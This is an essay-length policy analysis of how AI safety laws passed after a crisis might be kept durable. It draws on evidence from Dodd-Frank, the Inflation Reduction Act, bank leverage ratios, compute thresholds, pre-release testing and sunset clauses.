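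That advice is in tension with Maltzman and Shipan's result, since a bill that wins votes from both parties often comes from a diverse coalition. Ragusa's own earlier work adds to the tension. He tracked landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded every formal repeal of a provision. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* reports that laws passed under divided government were more durable, but only when he tracked them for long enough. The two studies measured different things. An amendment may repair or strengthen a law, as the 1939 amendments did for Social Security, whereas a repeal removes something. A compromise might therefore need more amending in its early years and still be harder to repeal.

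The largest of these datasets, and the most directly relevant to rules written after a shock, comes from *The roots of legislative durability*, a doctoral dissertation covering 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable provisions, usually in several committees, and voted on them before the end-of-session rush. They also tended to concern subjects Congress already had experience with. A law that Congress passed within weeks of an AI disaster would have none of these advantages.

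But it doesn't follow that slower deliberation would make such a law last. Congress may deliberate at length over subjects on which the parties already mostly agree, and that agreement could be what preserves the law. Legislators who expect hostile successors may also draft a law differently, in which case political hostility would affect both the drafting and the later attack. Like Lewis's count of surviving agencies, these studies also wouldn't show whether a rule that remained law was still enforced. And none of them directly measures what Patashnik thinks matters most, whether organised groups had adapted to the law and wanted to keep it. They support his view that politics after passage is dangerous, but the evidence for his remedy comes largely from the case studies.

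### The climate law that its beneficiaries did not save

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was close to a deliberate test of that remedy. It offered tax credits and other support for clean energy, and the lawmakers who wrote it expected the resulting factories and jobs to win it defenders in both parties. About three-quarters of the manufacturing investment that companies announced after the law passed went to districts with Republican representatives. In December 2024, President Biden predicted that Republican senators would stop his successor from taking it away.

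Ragusa, writing after the 2024 election, also gave Biden's climate law a good chance of surviving. Businesses stood to lose billions if it was repealed, and 18 House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits prematurely. The following summer, nearly all Republicans voted to gut the law. Olorunnipa reports in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* (2025) that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the law's main manufacturing credit, and that all 17 voted for the House bill. According to The New Republic, the result fell short of full repeal but did the most damage to the parts of the law that would have cut emissions most. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries for several more years.

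Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd investigated why the new factories had won so little support in *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy study. They compared presidential voting in counties that received clean-energy factories and in similar counties that did not, and found that the factories made no detectable difference to the Democratic vote in 2024. They then interviewed people around two battery plants, one in Michigan and one in Kentucky, which together promised 6,700 jobs. Almost everyone valued the jobs, but most credited the state or the company and thought the plants would go ahead whatever happened in Washington. Only leaders of the construction and electrical unions clearly saw the connection with federal policy. DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, describes research by another team, including Harvard's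 Dustin Tingley, which also found that local beneficiaries did not credit the federal lawmakers responsible.

The timing was also bad for the Michigan plant. Many of its future workers had not yet been hired or moved to the area, while neighbours who disliked it could already vote. In August 2024 those neighbours helped replace three local officials who had supported the plant. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that a few more years would have changed much, because both plants were already under way for other reasons and the federal credits only helped.

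People can see a factory, but the benefit of an AI safety rule is an accident that doesn't happen, and nobody can know whether they would have been among its victims. If thousands of promised jobs did not produce defenders for the climate law, general public gratitude for safety is unlikely to produce them for an AI rule. The climate law's failure does not refute Patashnik, who never claimed that benefits alone were enough, but it shows that a rule's potential defenders must also know that they depend on it and care about it more than about their party.

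### Who would defend AI safety rules?

Americans favour such rules by wide margins. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development. In a Pew Research Center report the same year, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

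Bank regulation was popular in 2010 too. A respondent who picks the cautious answer in a poll may never think about the subject when choosing a candidate. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, slower development, but most people would not expect to bear it themselves. These polls help a politician justify supporting a rule, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would punish a politician for quietly dropping it.

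State attorneys general are better equipped to defend the rules. They employ lawyers, can sue without waiting for a federal agency, and in most states have to win elections. In May 2025, 40 of them, from both parties, urged Congress to reject a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI when it reorganised its business. In January 2026, Kentucky's Republican attorney general sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, accusing it of endangering children.

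These officials will defend some rules more readily than others. A case about a child harmed by a chatbot has an identifiable victim and a claim under ordinary consumer law. A developer that skips testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may not have harmed anyone yet. An attorney general could still sue if state law required the test, but fewer voters would give them credit for it.

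People who have suffered harm can keep a shock in public memory long after news coverage fades. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in 1980, helped win the national drinking age of 21 in 1984, and that rule still stands. Parents whose children died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots have taken a similar role. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and they spoke at a Senate hearing that September. Their campaign supports rules on chatbots and children, but a frontier safety law prompted by an alarming capability or a near miss might have no bereaved families to campaign for it.

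### Groups that would earn money from the rules

Auditors and evaluators have a more dependable motive, because a rule that requires outside checks creates paid work for them. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave American accounting firms such work by requiring auditors to examine public companies' internal financial controls. Congress later exempted smaller companies and then many newly listed ones, but large established companies must still pay for the examination.

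The AI testing and auditing sector is tiny. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, each had at most a few dozen staff in 2025. METR did not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. This protected its independence, but it also meant that METR was not building the kind of business that lobbies for mandatory testing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits, started with about $7.5 million. In the near future, these groups will probably be more like the small expert organisations in *After Dodd-Frank* than like the accounting industry.

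A legal duty to buy audits does not guarantee auditors customers. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers, found only 18 that had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so some of those that posted nothing may be complying, and outsiders can't easily tell how many. Auditors will not spend much defending a law that brings them so little business.

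Insurers could become powerful defenders of safety rules because they lose money when a customer causes an accident. So far, many have preferred to avoid the risk. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. A few specialists have chosen to insure AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that began with $15 million in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to care how safely developers behave. The law could give insurers a reason by making developers liable for serious harm and requiring them to have insurance, although no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

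All these groups might defend rules that bring them income even if the rules don't improve safety. An auditor earns the same fee whether or not its checklist catches any faults, and earns more if the checklist grows. An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. A law could reduce the pressure to be lenient by having the regulator assign auditors and collect their fees from developers. Ineffective checklists are harder to prevent, though the regulator could plant known faults in test systems and drop auditors who miss them.

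Whistleblowers come closer to having an interest in the benefit itself. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. This has also created a group of lawyers with a reason to protect the programme. They earn nothing unless the SEC punishes a violation. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects employees who report serious dangers but offers them no such reward.

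### Would large developers defend the rules?

Developers that have already paid to comply with a rule might not want it repealed, especially if repeal would spare a rival the same expense. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law before it passed in September 2025. The law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans like those Anthropic and several competitors already had.

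David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company that October of running a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million a year could put a start-up out of business but would be minor for a company with billions in revenue. If the largest developers became the main defenders of a safety law, they would also have a lot of influence over what it required.

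California's law partly answers this charge because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Self-interest can also lead companies to support a good rule. The chemical maker DuPont came to support an international phase-out of the gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, and the phase-out worked. Anyone judging a rule should check whether it would reduce the danger even if its corporate supporters gained nothing from it.

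The largest AI companies are divided over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it considers excessive state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate funds for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party.

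The money on the pro-safety side shows that the cause can now organise in the way Olson thought large, scattered groups could not. But taking that much money from one developer makes the cause depend on that company's goodwill and finances. Victories in a single election would be weak evidence of lasting strength, because a national swing can elect candidates a fund happened to back.

Airlines reorganised their fleets and routes after deregulation in 1978, which made it expensive to return to the old system. AI developers have made no comparable changes. A developer can stop publishing safety reports or disband a testing team within weeks, and would save money by doing so. Developers would have more reason to keep testing after a rule was repealed if customers, insurers and lenders had written its tests into their own contracts, because a company that dropped the tests would then lose business.

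## The case for simple limits over detailed rules

An insurer or a customer can write a safety rule into a contract only if both sides can tell whether the developer has kept to it. This is easiest with a simple limit, such as a minimum ratio. The best-known argument for such limits is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech by Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England. They argued that financial regulators had responded to each crisis by adding detail, and that the detail made the rules worse at preventing the next one.

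### Why a crude rule can beat a precise one

A physicist calculating how to catch a frisbee would have to allow for wind, spin and gravity, but a dog catches one by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought regulators should also use simple rules, because regulators face uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, rather than risk, where the odds are known, as in a dice game. Regulators therefore have to estimate the odds from past events. A detailed model has more quantities to estimate from the same limited records, and it tends to overfit, which means that it fits accidents in those records as if they were lasting patterns.

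In their speech, the two officials illustrated the problem with artificial share prices generated from a formula they chose. They used models of different complexity to forecast how widely the prices would swing. The model that matched the true formula needed more than 400 years of daily data before it outperformed a much simpler one. Real markets behave differently, so the figure is only illustrative. But a typical bank model of loan losses uses 20 to 30 years of data, and a model of market losses may use less than five.

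International bank rules had come to depend on banks' own risk models. The first Basel Accord, a 1988 agreement on how much capital banks must hold, was 30 pages long and used five risk weights. The 2004 version encouraged big banks to estimate risks with their own models, and by 2012 a large bank's calculations could involve several million estimated quantities.

Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The leverage ratio divides capital by the bank's total assets. The risk-weighted capital ratio divides it by the assets after scaling each one by its estimated risk. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of ordinary company loans, which count in full, so both ratios are 4 per cent. The bank then swaps half the loans for highly rated mortgage securities, which count at 20 per cent of their value. Its risk-weighted assets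 fall to $60 billion and its risk-weighted ratio rises to 6.7 per cent, although it has raised no new capital. Its leverage ratio is still 4 per cent. The higher figure is justified if the securities are safe, but in 2008 many such securities were not.

Haldane and Madouros also thought that long rulebooks make supervisors defensive. Just as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary treatment, supervisors with thousands of items to check may protect themselves by checking them all, and miss the danger that matters. The two officials wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors with a shorter rulebook and more room for judgement. This part of their plan is less likely to last, because judgement tends to weaken in a long boom. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of discretion but were slow to use it. The ratio should hold up better, because it applies even when supervisors are not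 worried.

### Which measure predicted the failures of 2008?

Haldane and Madouros compared the leverage and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks worldwide that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of these banks later collapsed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the survivors, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

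They found the opposite ranking among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so those that wanted more risk may have kept to the minimum and bought riskier assets. Alternatively, a small bank's loans may be simple enough for risk weights to work. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) also found a difference by size among 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

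*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller version of the large-bank comparison. The team of Bank of England economists and psychologists from the Max Planck Institute in Berlin studied 116 banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009. For each of eleven measures, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors, giving equal weight to catching failures and avoiding false alarms. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio, 4.15 per cent, caught 74 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of about 22 points.

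These results support a narrower claim than the one in the speech. In 2006 banks still reported their risk-weighted ratios under the 1988 rules, which had only a few categories of risk. The researchers therefore compared a crude adjustment for risk with no adjustment, and could not tell how the elaborate 2004 models would have performed in the crisis. Aikman and colleagues examined those models only in simulations, where simpler weights generally did better. Setting minimum values for the models' estimates improved their performance a good deal. The speech also included preliminary results from the same project, so the two comparisons of large banks are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

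Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, asked whether several limits would do better than one. They took 76 large banks and combined the two capital ratios with a measure of stable funding, flagging any bank that fell below at least one of the three minimums. The leverage ratio alone did just as well when the target was to catch fewer than 80 per cent of failures. Above that level, the combination produced fewer false alarms and allowed each minimum to be less strict. Catching 85 per cent of failures required a minimum leverage ratio of 5 per cent on its own, but 4.15 per cent alongside the other two. The higher catch rates matter most because the failure of a giant bank does far more harm than an unnecessary inspection, and at those rates a few limits that cover different weaknesses work better than one.

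### The rules that Congress left for later

Lobbying can defeat even a measure that predicts failures well. The political case for simple limits is that writing a limit into the law itself leaves the industry fewer decisions to lobby over. Dodd-Frank left hundreds of decisions to regulators. After Congress passed the Act, agencies began work on 243 rules and 67 studies, according to a law firm's estimate reported by Philyaw in the trade publication HousingWire. If the industry had only a one-in-twenty chance of weakening any particular rule, it could still expect to weaken about twelve of the 243.

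Later counts were higher. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) listed 398 required rules, of which agencies had finished 123 and not yet proposed 141. The totals vary because Congress never drew up a list, and Davis Polk's *Where Are We on Dodd-Frank?* describes counting the rules as "more of an art than a science". In late 2016 regulators had still not finished several important rules, including limits on how much a large bank may have at stake with any single counterparty.

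Writing these rules is specialised work, which favours anyone who can pay for legal expertise. *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, a study of financial regulation, describes how often lawyers met the regulators carrying out the Act. It quotes Thomas Hale Boggs Jr., founder of the lobbying firm Squire Patton Boggs, who learned early that combining legal work with lobbying gets more done than lobbying alone.

Leaving rules to be written later also gives reformers an opening. *After Dodd-Frank* describes specialist groups that used the rule-making to defend the law, and it rejects the view that business simply subverted a good reform. If the statute had set a single number, both these groups and the banks' lawyers would have had less to work on.

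Maltzman and Shipan's follow-up project, which covers many laws, found that less complex ones last longer. Haldane and Madouros offered as evidence the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act, whose main restriction remained law for more than sixty years. This is weaker evidence because it is only one law, and regulators had loosened it well before Congress did.

Keeping a law simple is also difficult. The Volcker Rule began as a plain ban on speculation. But banks also buy securities to sell to customers, so regulators had to distinguish the two activities, and their consultation document ran to 298 pages. Haldane and Madouros blamed compromise and wanted a cleaner separation between the two kinds of banking. Such a separation removes the need to judge each trade, but it also forbids some harmless ones.

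### Where a single line fails

People change their behaviour when a rule attaches consequences to a number. Many French labour rules apply once a company reaches 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French companies just below that size. Banks can respond to a leverage limit by staying within it but taking more risk with each dollar of assets.

Buckmann and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing their sample by region. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where regulators had enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis, while the leverage ratio predicted it better in the rest of the world. This fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, although regional differences in risk could also explain it. If Goodhart's law is the explanation, the leverage ratio did well in 2008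 partly because most regulators had ignored it, and it will do less well now that they enforce it.

A single cut-off also treats different kinds of risk the same way. At the end of 2006 the Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent, and it later needed a rescue. Wachovia, a large American bank, had a ratio of 5.6 per cent, well above Aikman and colleagues' cut-off, and failed partly because of heavy exposure to subprime mortgages. Aikman and colleagues also built a short decision tree that added three yes-or-no checks to the leverage ratio. It correctly flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed, but it also flagged half of those that survived, and it still missed Wachovia.

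The benefit of a higher leverage ratio varies just as widely. In a 2025 note, Federal Reserve staff estimate that the same increase in the ratio lowers the yearly chance of failure by 0.28 percentage points at high-risk community banks and by 0.02 points at low-risk ones. Low-risk banks therefore have a respectable argument for loosening the requirement, because it benefits them much less.

Loosening a simple limit may require changing only one number, as when Congress raised the $50 billion threshold for stricter bank supervision in 2018.

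### How regulators loosened the leverage rule in 2025

In 2014 American regulators set a tougher leverage ratio for the country's largest banking groups. Every large bank already needed capital worth at least 3 per cent of its total exposure, which includes some commitments not counted among its assets. Under the new rule, the parent companies of the largest banks needed more than 5 per cent to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses, and the insured banks they owned needed 6 per cent to count as well capitalised.

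In November 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced those figures. Their *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) requires a parent company to meet the 3 per cent minimum plus half of its surcharge for systemic importance, a percentage that reflects its size, complexity and connections to other firms. The same formula applies to its banks, except that the addition cannot exceed 1 per cent. The rule took effect on April 1, 2026, and banks could adopt it from January 1. If a group's surcharge is 1.5 per cent, its bank now needs 3.75 per cent instead of 6, which lowers the leverage requirement for a bank with $1 trillion of exposure from $60 billion to $37.5 billion.

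The regulators had a serious argument for the 2025 change. When the leverage ratio is the requirement that constrains a bank, a government bond takes up as much capital as a risky loan, so the bank has a reason to prefer the loan. It may also stop trading government bonds when sellers most need a buyer. During the turmoil of March 2020, dealers were reluctant to take on more government bonds, and the Fed excluded those bonds and central bank deposits from the calculation for a year. Supporters of the 2025 change added that both kinds of asset had grown faster than regulators expected in 2014, so the ratio constrained banks more often than anyone had intended. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Miran (2025), then a Fed governor, wanted to go further and exclude those assets permanently.

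Barr (2025) dissented in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*. He calculated that the rule cut required capital at the largest groups' banks by $219 billion, or 28 per cent. At the parent companies the cut was only $13 billion, or 1.4 per cent, because their risk-weighted requirements still applied. Without those requirements, the parents' cut would have been about $209 billion. He doubted that the change would do much for bond trading, which happens mainly in separate securities subsidiaries, and expected the groups to pay much of the freed capital to shareholders. He also objected that regulators had made a fairly transparent ratio harder for outsiders to follow by tying it to a measure of risk.

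This episode supports both sides of the argument about simplicity. By changing a few figures, regulators loosened the rule for every giant bank at once. They adopted the change less than five months after publishing the proposal, and they needed no vote in Congress, which had required a leverage limit for large banks but let regulators set the percentage. But everyone could see the change, and Barr could put a dollar value on it the same day. The public never gets such a figure when supervisors become less assertive. The 3 per cent minimum also survived, and the stricter standard had lasted eleven years, despite a 2018 proposal to weaken it.

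Writing a number into a statute does not always protect it. Congress wrote the $50 billion threshold into Dodd-Frank, and it lasted eight years. In both cases, people outside the industry acknowledged that the number had a real flaw. A simple limit may be easiest to weaken when its defenders cannot honestly say that the number is right.

### Drawing the line by computing power

AI law already has a simple limit of this kind. A compute threshold is a line drawn at a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which duties apply. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard estimate is

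operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from the work that each parameter requires for each token: about two operations to produce a prediction and four to calculate how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took more than 10^25 operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer of a model this size would have extra duties in Europe, including safety evaluations and reporting serious incidents. California's 2025 law starts at 10^26 operations, nearly three times as much computing as such a model uses.

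A developer can work out before training whether it will cross a compute threshold, and a small company can easily see that it is exempt. Regulators can check the answer against records of how many chips ran and for how long. But a compute threshold does less than a leverage ratio, because it only settles which developers have duties. The duties themselves may be long, vague or still unwritten. If they are unclear, the law leaves most of the openings that Dodd-Frank left, even with a clear threshold. In Europe, missing technical standards have already given legislators a reason to delay other parts of the AI Act.

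Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, by Epoch's estimates. Both totals will have risen since, but many developers keep their figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. In a 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above Europe's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above California's 10^26 threshold.

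Meanwhile, developers have learned to do more with less computing. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train would take only 5 × 10^24 two years later, half of the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on 37 billion parameters used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 was far better at both than the Llama model, which had taken roughly ten times as much computing to train and was above the threshold.

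The formula also covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and on letting a finished model work longer on each answer. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing to train than the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages. The European and Californian laws both count computing that a developer uses to improve a model after pretraining, but not computing that the model uses to answer questions. A user who pays for more computing can therefore get abilities that the training total does not reflect.

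A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow. As chips get cheaper, it covers more developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, and they have good reason to complain. Training also becomes more efficient, so dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold. The broadening is likely to cause more political trouble because it creates opponents, as happened with mid-sized banks under Dodd-Frank. Both laws provide for officials to revisit the threshold, but officials could use the same procedure to raise it too far.

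In a 2024 paper defending compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended them only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. That is a sensible use. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold could still do serious harm, so a regulator also needs the power to examine models below it, as the European Commission has.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, prefers an approach closer to risk weighting. He would multiply a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. This would distinguish a sealed-off research model from one with free access to the internet, and he thinks requirements that rise gradually are harder to game than a single threshold. But the factors are estimates. A model trained with 10^26 operations scores 4 × 10^25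 if its factors are 0.8 and 0.5. If the developer persuades the regulator that the first should be 0.4, the score halves even though the model is just as dangerous. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum for the second factor, so that a highly capable model cannot score almost zero just because its developer has isolated it. Aikman and colleagues' floors on bank models worked similarly.

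### Reporting deadlines and tests before release

A reporting deadline does not become outdated as AI advances, the way a compute threshold does. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and anyone can check whether a report was on time. It is harder to decide what counts as an incident, and a company that investigates less will find fewer incidents to report. Since 2018, EU privacy law has required organisations to report most data breaches within 72 hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. The narrower requirement would probably reduce reporting more than the longer deadline, though it is less noticeable.

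A ban on releasing a model until an outsider has tested it is just as easy to state, and American drug law is an encouraging precedent. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, so the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress made companies wait for the regulator's approval, a requirement that is still in force.

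One reason may be that drug companies suffer when their regulator runs short of money. If the CFPB stops working, by contrast, lenders face fewer examinations. If drug reviewers fall behind, companies cannot sell the drugs awaiting review, and in 1992 the industry accepted fees that paid for more reviewers. Required approval could give AI developers the same interest in a well-funded tester. It would also give them a reason to press for quick and undemanding tests. Independent evaluators with a few dozen staff could not examine every new model, so the ban would need its own threshold.

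The ban would also miss models that a developer uses only internally. Mehta points out that companies often deploy their most capable systems inside the company first, where regulation is weakest. A developer could obey the ban for months while using such a model to write code and run experiments. A compute threshold with duties that begin during training would cover that model, and a testing requirement would catch weaknesses that can't be inferred from the amount of compute used.

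## The case for scheduled review, expiry and automatic adjustment

A compute threshold chosen for one generation of models will be wrong for a later one, and a list of required tests goes out of date just as quickly. Lawmakers can plan for this by writing a review clause, a sunset clause or an automatic trigger into the rule. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule at a set time while it stays in force. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An automatic trigger adjusts the requirement by formula. Some people support these devices mainly to get rid of bad rules, not to make rules last.

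### Why Romano wants crisis laws to expire

The best-known case for sunset clauses in finance is law professor Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). She thinks legislators in a crisis act before anyone understands what went wrong, because newspapers and voters demand a response and legislators who want to be re-elected can't wait years for investigators to agree. Congress therefore takes up proposals that campaigners have already prepared, often for a different problem. After the Enron fraud, it copied a requirement for audited financial controls from a 1991 law on banks and applied it to public companies of every size, without working out what that would cost small ones.

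Romano does not think expertise would solve this. The regulators who wrote the Basel Accords were experts and usually had years to deliberate. They still favoured mortgages and government bonds, which encouraged banks around the world to hold the same assets, and those assets were at the centre of the crises that followed. Firms also adapt to rules, so a rule that works at first may do harm later.

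Correcting a mistake in a law can take much longer than making it, because opponents can block the correction at several points in Congress. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit of internal controls. With a sunset clause, a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it.

Romano proposes that a crisis law lapse after five or six years. The law would list the questions for the review, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more for credit. Congress and the president would appoint a panel of independent experts to collect the evidence and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the committees of Congress did not act on the recommendation, it would automatically go to a vote of the full House and Senate. She adds these steps because legislators who have moved on to other subjects might otherwise treat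 the review as a formality. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, expect crisis laws to contain some inadequate provisions as well as misguided ones, which suggests that a review could strengthen some provisions as well as remove others.

In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws, which required legislators to review agencies periodically and decide whether to keep them. Romano cites studies that judged the reviews successful on balance because agencies improved their operations, although no major agency closed. Several states dropped the reviews because they took too much time. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds mixed economic results, with gains mainly in the early rounds, when legislators clear out a backlog of low-value programmes. Many of these reviews covered licensing boards, which the licensed professions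 usually want to keep, so the reviews are weak evidence about what would happen to a rule that a rich industry wants to end.

### Renewing a rule during a boom

*Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) quotes Coffee's objection that sunset clauses would require reformers to win twice, the second time after the public had lost interest. Coffee also considers sunsets one-sided, because a law that imposes rules would expire while a law that removes them would not. McDonnell has some sympathy for Romano's aims because he thinks governments get both halves of the cycle wrong. But he calls it foolhardy to expect Congress to renew good but tough rules when the industry's influence is at its height.

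The history of the Dodd-Frank Act supports them. Under Romano's timetable it would have come up for renewal in 2015 or 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Nearly all Republican members had voted against it in 2010. Congress could have ended the act by not renewing it, which would have left President Obama no repeal bill to veto.

Romano replies that lobbying between crises is less one-sided than Coffee supposes. Unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, and companies often disagree among themselves, as large and small ones did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She adds that if the industry does dominate agencies then, a renewal debate in Congress would at least take place in public, where reporters could follow it. That is a good reason to hold the debate, but not a reason for the law to end if the debate produces no result.

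Taub wants Congress to debate a law again in "sunlight hearings" about five or six years after a crisis, while the law stays in force. The campaigners who had pushed for the law would take part because they would remember what it was supposed to do. She opposes expiry dates because she expects legislators to draft carelessly if they think a law is temporary. She also thinks banks would gain most by letting a whole act lapse and then lobbying for the changes they wanted.

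Taub also worries that an expiry date would leave businesses unsure which rules to plan for. Romano points out that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has had to seek periodic renewal since 1974, and that the derivatives market has been highly inventive. But when the commission's authorisation ran out in 2013, Congress kept funding it. Traders had little reason to fear that the commission or its rules would vanish, so its history is weak evidence of how businesses would respond to a real expiry date.

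The two scholars also disagree about how ignorant Congress is after a crisis. Taub notes that by the time Dodd-Frank passed, an official commission had been hearing witnesses since January 2010 and more than 100 books on the crisis had appeared. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the broader premise that crises tend to drive financial laws, arguing that a wide range of events prompts them. Romano's premise may fit AI better than it fits finance. Banking panics resemble one another, and economists have studied them for generations, whereas a serious AI accident might have few precedents. There is a separate dispute about whether crisis rules are too strict.

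Congress could answer Coffee's complaint about one-sidedness by attaching reviews to laws that loosen rules. The law that raised the threshold for strict bank supervision passed in May 2018, so a five-year review would have been due in May 2023, two months after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

### One testing duty, three defaults

Suppose that after a serious AI accident, Congress requires developers to let an outside body test every frontier model before release. Six years later, there hasn't been another accident, some of the tests are obsolete, and developers complain about the cost. Under the Senate's usual rules, opponents of a bill can filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end the debate.

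A bill to renew or repeal the duty needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block either. If the duty has between 41 and 59 supporters, it therefore lapses under a sunset clause, which ends it unless Congress renews it, and continues without one. But a permanent duty may also keep obsolete tests, since 41 senators can block a bill to update them.

Now suppose the duty continues, but an independent panel must publish proposed changes in the sixth year. The same Senate leaves the duty in force. The panel can recommend dropping the obsolete tests and adding better ones. This gives legislators who want to fix the law a specific text to vote on, though the legislature may still ignore it.

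Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a stronger version of this design in a 1982 book. Congress would have to vote on the recommendation, but the programme would continue if Congress did not adopt it. He chose that default because he feared a minority could use a sunset clause to destroy a programme most legislators supported. Romano would keep the sunset clause and limit debate on renewal, as the Senate does for some budget bills, so that a simple majority could renew the programme.

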